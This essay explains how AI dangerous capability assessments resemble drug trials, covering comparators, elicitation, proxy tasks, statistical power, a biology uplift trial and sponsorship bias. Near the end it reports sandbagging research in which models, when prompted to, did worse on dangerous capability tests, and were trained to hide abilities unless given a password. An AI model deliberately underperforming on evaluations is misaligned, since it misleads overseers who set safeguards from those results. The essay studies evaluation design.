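# Reading AI dangerous capability assessments as drug trials: comparators, doses, endpoints and statistical power

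## What can be chosen when a drug or an AI model is tested?

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model could give serious help towards large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these assessments before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies it. Medicine has a similar but much older practice, in which a drug's sponsor tests it on people before it reaches the market. The sponsor, most often the manufacturer, pays for the trials and usually designs them. Before they measure anything, both sponsor and developer choose what to compare the product with, how much of it to use, what to count as the outcome, and how many people or attempts to include. Each of these is a design lever, a choice about how a test runs that can change its result without changing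 the product. AI safety researchers have begun to borrow the vocabulary and rules of drug trials, although a developer does not always want from a test what a sponsor wants.

### A drug trial with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure and wants to know whether it prevents strokes. It recruits 1,000 patients and randomly assigns 500 to take 10 milligrams of the pill every day and 500 to take a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. After five years, the company counts 50 strokes in the placebo group and 30 in the drug group.

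Trials assign patients to groups at random because people who choose a treatment tend to differ from people who don't in age, income or how ill they already are, and any of these could produce a difference in stroke rates. Random assignment spreads such differences over both groups, including the ones nobody thought to record. The groups can still differ by chance, and most of the statistics in a trial report exist to account for that.

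In this trial the comparator is a placebo, the dose is 10 milligrams, the endpoint is a stroke within five years, and the sample size is 1,000. The company could instead have compared the pill with an established drug, given 20 milligrams, or enrolled only 200 patients. It could also have followed patients for only twelve weeks and measured their blood pressure. Blood pressure would then be a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. The dose normally comes from earlier work. *A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which a Phase I trial gives the compound to a small number of healthy volunteers to assess safety, tolerability and dosing, and a Phase II trial then looks for early signs of benefit in a larger group of patients.

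The risk of a stroke was 10% on placebo and 6% on the drug. The **risk difference** is the gap between them, 4 percentage points. The **risk ratio** is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, 0.6. "Four fewer strokes per hundred patients" and "a 40% cut in risk" both describe this result. If the risks had been 1% and 0.6%, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the difference would be only 0.4 percentage points.

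This difference could be due to chance. Suppose the pill does nothing. Then 80 of these 1,000 people would have had a stroke whichever group they were in, and random assignment happened to put 50 of them in one group and 30 in the other. Random assignment would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about three times in a hundred. That figure, 0.03, is the **p-value**, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the drug has no effect.

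A **confidence interval** is more informative because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the company repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In this trial, the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points for the risk difference and from 0.39 to 0.93 for the risk ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence of some benefit, but the size of that benefit remains quite uncertain.

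**Power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The company can compute it before recruiting anyone. If the pill cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, a trial of 1,000 patients has a power of roughly 60%, so about four such trials in ten would miss a drug that works. With 2,000 patients the power is about 90%, and with 200 it is below 20%. If the company had run the 200-patient version and seen the same proportions, 10 strokes against 6, the risk ratio would again be 0.6, but the p-value would be about 0.4 and the interval would stretch from 3.5 points of harm to 11.5 points of benefit. This would be a null result, meaning that it shows no statistically significant difference between the groups. It would be compatible both with a worthless pill and with one that works better than the company had hoped.

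### What developers test for, and how

Developers assess models before release largely because their own safety policies attach consequences to the results. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had revised it to version 3.3 by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, and that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the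 associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models and that state laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Under the framework, a model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.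 Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. The company gave two reasons, the Astra finding and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It also reported that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI took these first steps after a test failed to rule out the capability, and concluded that Astra met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

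Classifying a model against Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons can take a lot of judgement. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The company released the model to the public as Fable, with safeguards that block risky biology and cyber tasks, and only to vetted users as Mythos, with looser safeguards. It ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for others.

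The assessments behind such judgements take three common forms.

**Question sets.** The model answers a fixed list of questions and the testers mark the answers, often automatically. For some years models scored below experts, so developers could use question sets to help rule out risk. Models now outscore experts on most of the biology sets. The research organisation METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. METR concludes that question sets alone are no longer enough.

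**Tasks the model does alone.** The testers give the model a goal and the means to pursue it, then check what it produces. The model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The testers usually cap its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. The task is normally a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the harmful one. For instance, Anthropic's biology tests include predicting how altered shells of adeno-associated virus, which causes no known disease, will package DNA.

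**Uplift studies** measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a model compared with a stated alternative. They compare participants who have access to a model with a control group that does not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared how novices with language models and novices with only the internet did on biology problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education, and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of these studies were randomised trials. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

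*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. Some mean any gain in human performance from AI, while others mean only help to malicious actors. OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans.

Cost explains part of the mix. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, puts the cost of a question set at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of an adequately sized uplift study at millions. METR's figures show a much smaller gap, with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, against an estimated $0.4 million for one leading virology question set and $2.9 million for a broader biology one. The two kinds of study differ more in how easily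 they can be repeated. A developer can run an existing question set on each new model for a fraction of what it cost to build. A team of four took more than a year to set up and run the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were at work.

### The four choices side by side

| In a drug trial | In a dangerous capability assessment | What the two have in common |
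|---|---|---|
| Comparator: a placebo or a rival drug | Control condition: internet access or an older model | Any effect is a difference from this baseline |
| Dose | Elicitation and scaffolding, including the token budget | Each sets how intensively the test uses the product |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Proxy task, such as work with a harmless virus | Each stands in for an outcome that testers cannot practically or ethically observe |
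| Number of patients | Number of participants, or of runs by the model | Each limits how small an effect the test can reliably detect |

The table fits uplift studies best, since they have a control group in the medical sense. A question set instead compares the model's score with that of human experts or an earlier model, and its sample size depends on the number of questions and how many times the model attempts each. Running a model costs much less than enrolling a patient, but repeating a run is not equivalent to adding a patient, because a thousand attempts at one task give a precise success rate for that task and little information about others.

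### Earlier comparisons with medicine

SecureBio sorts evidence about AI and biological risk into tiers, with theoretical argument at the bottom, then tests of the model alone, then uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents at the top. It describes the tests of the model alone as "akin to in vitro studies in drug discovery", experiments on cells or molecules in glassware that give a drug company better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms and cost far less than a clinical trial. Vaccine researchers use "correlates of protection", immune measurements that are easy to take, to estimate how well a vaccine will work in patients. SecureBio proposes similar "correlates of uplift", test scores that track the results of uplift studies closely enough for a developer to rerun the test on every new model and skip the study. Nobody has established such a correlate yet, and SecureBio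 calls the link between test scores and potential harm poorly understood. It also argues that the comparison with medicine is limited, because the harm from a false negative is bounded in drug approval but could be catastrophic with biological weapons, so people deciding about AI will have to act on less certainty than a drug regulator would accept.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws on the history of drug safety. Early approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine came to require adequately powered trials with preregistered plans. Kaur argues that medicine kept using trials but learned to limit its claims to what a trial's power could support, and to accept a surrogate endpoint only where it predicts the real one in the patients concerned. Kaur wants AI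 safety tests to meet the same two conditions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for uplift studies, drawing on clinical research, economics, psychology and software engineering. It finds that medical checklists do not fully transfer to AI because they assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a developer may update a model partway through. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had experienced this problem. They also reported that it is hard to keep AI away from a control group because so many everyday tools now include it.

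Hong and colleagues wrote up their study as a clinical trial. They registered it in advance with a single primary outcome, fixed their statistical plan before learning which group each participant had been in, and reported risk ratios with confidence intervals and p-values, so a reader used to drug trials can follow it.

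## How does one uplift study look when read as a drug trial?

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues describe. The trial tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and was the largest public trial of its kind.

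The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Each worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. The team gave them objectives, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, the same harmless kind Anthropic uses in its biology tests.

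An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Drug trials use placebos to keep patients from knowing which group they are in. Participants in this study could tell whether they had a chatbot, but the team hid the group assignments from almost everyone else. Two couriers who had no part in judging the results collected samples under code names. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before measuring them, and the people who assessed and analysed the results did not know which ones came from AI users.

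Medical reviewers look closely at changes made after a trial is registered, and this team made several. On the second day it eased the rule for moving on from micropipetting because few people were passing. After the last session it cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original level, because the limited supplies provided made the original hard to reach. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. The team made all these changes before the analysts learned who had used AI, so the analysts could not have chosen them to favour one group.

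### The comparator and the dose

Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and the AI group could also use AI models. Drug researchers call this an add-on design, in which everyone gets the usual treatment and one group also gets the new drug. The trial therefore measured what the models add to the internet. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Neither group could email, message or post questions on forums, so nobody could ask an expert. Four people in the internet group reported using an AI tool at least once, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

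The dose is harder to define because participants in the AI group could switch freely between the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of general training in using AI models before random assignment.

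After that, members of the AI group chose their own dose. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but total usage over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although METR thinks doing so may help with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

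Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users did better at cell culture. They did not check this for the later tasks because too few people succeeded at them. The odds of success (the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail) were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra usage, but the 95% interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images uploaded did not predict success either.

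The team takes this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more of a drug produces more of an effect. The evidence is weak because the interval is also consistent with a strong relationship, and because participants chose how much to use. Someone who asks hundreds of questions may be a skilled user or may be stuck. A drug company looking for the right dose avoids this problem by assigning different doses at random, which Active Site did not do.

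### The endpoint and the result

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site chose it because anyone who fails at one of the three cannot make a virus from start to finish. Many heart trials also combine several outcomes, but they usually count a patient who has any one of them, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death. Requiring all three tasks gives a trial fewer events than counting any one of them would.

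Four of the 77 people in the AI group reached the endpoint, against five of the 76 in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
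| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The p-values come from a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the AI group did better.

Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.059, but the test that the team first registered, in its simplest form, gives about 0.04 on the same counts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. However, excluding people after random assignment can bring back the differences between groups that the assignment removed. The team also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive. The AI group succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner, which makes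 some real benefit on this task more plausible, but none of these figures alone would satisfy a drug regulator.

### Why nine finishers are too few

The team planned for many more successes. Based on pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power.

The planners had assumed that the internet group would have success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. They were nearly right about cell culture, but the actual rates for cloning and virus production were 18% and 12%. Because the endpoint required success at every task, the shortfalls compounded, and only 6.6% of the group met it.

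With so few finishers, one or two people can change the result. Had two more members of the AI group succeeded, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The AI group would have needed 13 finishers to the internet group's five for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Adding people who were almost certain to fail in either group would have provided little information about whether AI makes a difference. When success is rare, statistical power depends roughly on the number of people who succeed, and this trial had nine.

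Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's observed completion rate of 6.6%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in completion to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The team had designed the trial to detect an effect equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.9, so it had roughly a one in four chance of missing an effect with that odds ratio.

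Whether the result excludes the planned effect also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The planners expected a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI, so a difference of 21.6 points is very unlikely under the conditions of this trial. The planned risk ratio was about 2.1, which is within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial can therefore exclude a large rise in the share of novices who finish, but not a doubling of a small share.

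### What the other measurements add

Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. The model treats the tasks as related, so results from tasks where many people succeeded make the estimates more precise for tasks where few did. It also allows for differences in ability between participants. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with mild assumptions about which effects are plausible and gives a probability for each possible size of effect.

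The model estimates that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and puts the probability of any benefit at about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates are better than the primary endpoint alone can give, but much of the information comes from micropipetting and cell culture, where most people succeeded. The model assumes that help with those tasks is informative about help with cloning and virus production.

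The team also broke the four main tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning. A second Bayesian analysis put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The lead at 21 steps is less impressive than it looks, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A group whose only advantage is starting more often will tend to lead at most later steps too. The models did seem to help people get started. In cloning, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

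### Who paid for the trial

The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models tested, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation also gave a grant. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on an advisory board that advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or how the team carried it out. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with study design and operations.

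A drug sponsor usually has much more control than this, though the trial was still not fully independent, because an industry representative sat on the board that cleared the paper for publication. But the design shows little sign that the team wanted a null result. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, and a team hoping for a small effect would have had good reason to leave them on so that the models refused some requests. The trial had low power because the team overestimated how well novices would do, as did people with no role in the trial.

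In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

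### What a reader would conclude

The primary endpoint does not show whether AI models help or hinder work in a laboratory, because the result is compatible with AI making completion anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, but that a precise estimate would need more people.

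The paper as a whole suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, especially with cell culture and with getting further into a task. A very large effect on a typical task is unlikely. It is still unknown whether this help changed how many people could finish all the core work. In medicine, when a trial misses its primary endpoint, researchers normally treat encouraging secondary results as ideas for the next trial. This convention stops a sponsor from searching the data until it finds a benefit to advertise. For a dangerous capability, following that convention would mean setting aside the trial's main hints of danger, so it makes sense to give them more weight here than a drug regulator would.

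The forecasters also learned from how badly the internet group did. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again after they had seen the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fall of that size seems reasonable. The trial had too little power to determine how much AI helps, but it showed that few novices finish the work in eight weeks with or without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

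Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, because newer models make fewer errors in biology, people are getting better at using AI, and others may build tools that make the models more useful. In METR's account of the trial, co-author Luca Righetti adds that a trial like this measures the model's ability and its users' skill together, so slow learners can hide how much the model could help someone else. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attempt would be, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project.

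A later analysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models themselves caused many of the failures. In molecular cloning, 56 people had requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original data implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56), which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

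Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the participants who used the wrong materials might have failed anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with newer models could find considerably more uplift even if the novices' manual skills were no better.

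## Which result does the party running the test want?

Active Site does not sell the models it tested, and its results could not have forced it to delay a product. A developer testing its own model can lose money if it finds that the model is dangerous. A drug company also has a financial stake in its trials, but it wants a positive result when it tests for a benefit and a negative one when it tests for side effects.

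### When a sponsor wants a difference

The sponsor of an efficacy trial, which tests whether a drug works, gains from a large difference between the drug and its comparator. The standard estimate of how this interest affects results comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report efficacy results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 in every 100 studies with other funding reported favourable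 efficacy results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or staff from knowing who received the drug. A reader who checks a trial only for the standard faults will miss whatever causes the gap. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005), Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, argues that companies don't need to falsify anything because they can ask the "right" questions, such as how a new drug compares with a treatment known to be inferior, or with too low a dose of a good one. Smith cites a 1994 review by Rochon and colleagues of 56 manufacturer-funded trials of arthritis drugs, none of which gave a result unfavourable to the manufacturer. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* reports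 that Rochon and colleagues also found that when a trial compared drugs at unequal doses, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher one.

A company's drugs might also do well in the trials it funds simply because it pays to test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, the manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival company's drug. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three trials with other funders. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved.

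For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%.

The sponsorship effect was 39% for pairs of drugs with at least one independent trial, and 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other. The funders in the second comparison were often rivals, each wanting its own drug to win. The larger effect there is easier to explain by the funders' interests than by a general difference between industry and academic research.

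Most of the effect seems to arise after a trial has ended. Sponsors' trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Oostrom had results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If four trials were run for every one in the data, the missing ones could account for about 90% of the effect. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, but records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also suggest selective publication. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* describes a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, in which a quarter of the trials remained unpublished, mostly those with unfavourable results.

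Observable features of the trials and their patients, such as dosage, trial length and how ill the patients were, explained only about 4% of Oostrom's sponsorship effect. The interval around that figure runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Oostrom's method also holds the rival drug constant, so it leaves out any advantage a sponsor gains by picking a weak rival, and Oostrom found in a separate analysis that companies do pick weaker rivals.

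### When the same sponsor wants no difference

A manufacturer has a strong motive to promote a drug's effectiveness while "downplaying the risks", as the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Funding Effect* puts it. When a trial compares side effects, the best result for the sponsor is no difference between the drug and its comparator.

In *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies*, Nieto, Mazon and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of anti-inflammatory drugs that many people with asthma take every day. These drugs can slow children's growth and suppress the body's own steroid hormones, and the risks rise with the dose. The team searched the literature using criteria set beforehand and found 275 studies with funding from the drug's manufacturer and 229 with no pharmaceutical funding. The studies dated from 1993 to 2002, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company-Funded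 Asthma Drug Studies More Positive*. Statistically significant adverse effects were found in 34.5% of the manufacturer-funded studies and 65.1% of the others.

The gap almost disappeared once Nieto and colleagues adjusted for dose and other design features. Funded studies were 0.53 times as likely as other studies to find significant harm before the adjustment (0.44 to 0.64) and 0.94 times as likely after it (0.77 to 1.15). They also adjusted for the use of parallel groups, in which each patient takes only one treatment. Giving each patient both treatments in turn removes the differences between patients, so a trial with the same number of patients can detect a smaller effect.

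Manufacturer-funded studies thus found less harm largely because their designs were less able to detect it. Companies didn't necessarily choose low doses to hide side effects, since low doses are right for many patients and academics worried about side effects have good reason to study high ones. But whatever the motive, a doctor would be wrong to take the lack of findings as evidence of safety at every dose. Interpretation also differed with funding. Among studies that did find a significant increase in adverse effects, researchers with manufacturer funding were 3.68 times as likely as others to call the drug safe.

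Beyond this one class of drugs, there is little evidence on harm. Only four of the papers in Cochrane's review covered it, and their combined ratio for results favourable to the sponsor was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That interval is consistent with sponsored studies being nearly three times as likely to report reassuring results, although the review describes the harms results as "similar" in sponsored and other studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, found sponsored studies less likely to report harms.

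Drug companies sometimes want a null result on efficacy too, when the product is someone else's. Oostrom describes a trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 review of trials had concluded worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed the new trial, which found the remedy ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest advocates did not expect it to help such patients.

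A sponsor that wants to show a benefit needs a test good enough to detect one, while a poor test is enough for a sponsor that wants to find no difference. This may be why visible design choices explained little of the gap in Oostrom's trials but nearly all of it in the corticosteroid studies, though the two analyses also covered different drugs and used different methods.

### What a developer gains by finding little

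Developers usually benefit from finding that a model adds little to what people can already do, because a finding of danger can lead to extra safeguards, delay or a restricted release, as happened with OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos.

Restrictions of this kind cost developers money because customers want the best model available. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models. The company added that capabilities may then advance faster than its ability to develop and apply matching safety measures. *AI Sandbagging*, a paper on models that deliberately underperform in tests, notes that developers may have incentives for evaluations to understate what a model can do.

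A developer therefore wants the opposite result from a drug sponsor testing efficacy, and much the same result as a sponsor checking for side effects. The table shows, for each design choice, the option that helps each party get the result it wants.

| Lever | Sponsor testing for a benefit | Sponsor testing for side effects | Developer testing for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A placebo, a weak rival drug, or a good rival at too low a dose | A rival drug with many side effects, or a rival at too high a dose | A strong baseline, such as a control group that already has a capable older model |
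| Dose or elicitation | High enough for the full benefit | Low | Little elicitation, with a simple scaffold and a small token budget |
| Endpoint or proxy task | A surrogate that the drug changes quickly in most patients | A rare harm, or one that appears only after the trial ends | A task so hard that few people or runs succeed |
| Number of patients, participants or runs | Large | Small | Small, if a null result is enough to clear the model |

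Sponsors and developers have an incentive to choose settings that help them, but those settings may still be the right ones. Surrogate endpoints, for example, are common because they shorten trials by years. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that 189 of 192 trials comparing statins, which lower cholesterol, measured only surrogate outcomes, and only about half of those trials disclosed industry funding.

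The first column also has an exception. A company that wants its drug to look equal to an established rival gains from finding no difference, and Smith lists trials "too small to show differences from competitor drugs" among the industry's methods. In that case the efficacy sponsor, like the AI developer, benefits from a small sample.

The sponsor of a drug trial wants to show that the drug has benefits and few side effects, and pursuing one aim often limits the other. The same patients usually supply the data on both, so a company that lowers the dose to avoid side effects may also lose the benefit. This limit is weak for inhaled corticosteroids because they give much of their benefit at low doses.

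It is weaker still for a developer, which can test a model's commercial skills and its dangerous ones separately, putting a lot of effort into the first and little into the second. The two may even be separable inside the model. *AI Sandbagging* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when prompted to, did worse on dangerous capability tests while keeping their scores on harmless ones. It also describes models trained to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. These experiments show what is technically possible, but not whether developers do anything similar.

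### An illustrative payoff model

The model below uses mostly invented numbers. It covers only study size, because a larger study costs every party more, and that cost can either oppose or reinforce a party's interest in the result.

Take the invented blood-pressure pill again and assume that it works. The trial has a power of about 18% with 200 patients, 60% with 1,000 and 90% with 2,000. Suppose a positive result is worth $500 million to the sponsor and each patient costs $35,000. The 1,000-patient trial then costs $35 million, the average that Oostrom gives for a late-stage trial. The sponsor's expected gain is

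power × $500 million − cost of the trial.

Enlarging the trial from 1,000 patients to 2,000 costs the sponsor another $35 million, but the extra 30 percentage points of power are worth $150 million, so the sponsor does better by paying for the larger trial.

Now suppose that a developer runs an uplift study on a model that really does give dangerous help. For simplicity, let each study size have the same power as before. Each participant costs $12,000, roughly what METR's figure for the trial by Hong and colleagues implies. If the study detects the uplift, the developer has to add safeguards and delay the release, which costs it $100 million. Its expected cost is

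power × $100 million + cost of the study.

That comes to about $20 million with 200 participants and $114 million with 2,000. The small study is cheaper and less likely to find anything, so in this version the developer has no financial reason to enlarge it. Running no study would be cheaper still, and only a law or the company's own policy would prevent that.

The picture changes if a missed danger can hurt the company later. Let *M* be the loss that the developer should expect if it releases the dangerous model without knowing. *M* is the probability of serious harm multiplied by what the harm would cost the company in damages, penalties and lost customers. A 1% chance of a $15 billion loss, for example, gives an *M* of $150 million. Assume for now that detection leads to safeguards that prevent the harm entirely. The expected cost becomes

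power × $100 million + (1 − power) × *M* + cost of the study.

| Study size | Power | Sponsor's expected gain | Developer's expected cost, *M* = 0 | Developer's expected cost, *M* = $80m | Developer's expected cost, *M* = $150m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | $83m | $20m | $86m | $143m |
| 1,000 | 60% | $265m | $72m | $104m | $132m |
| 2,000 | 90% | $380m | $114m | $122m | $129m |

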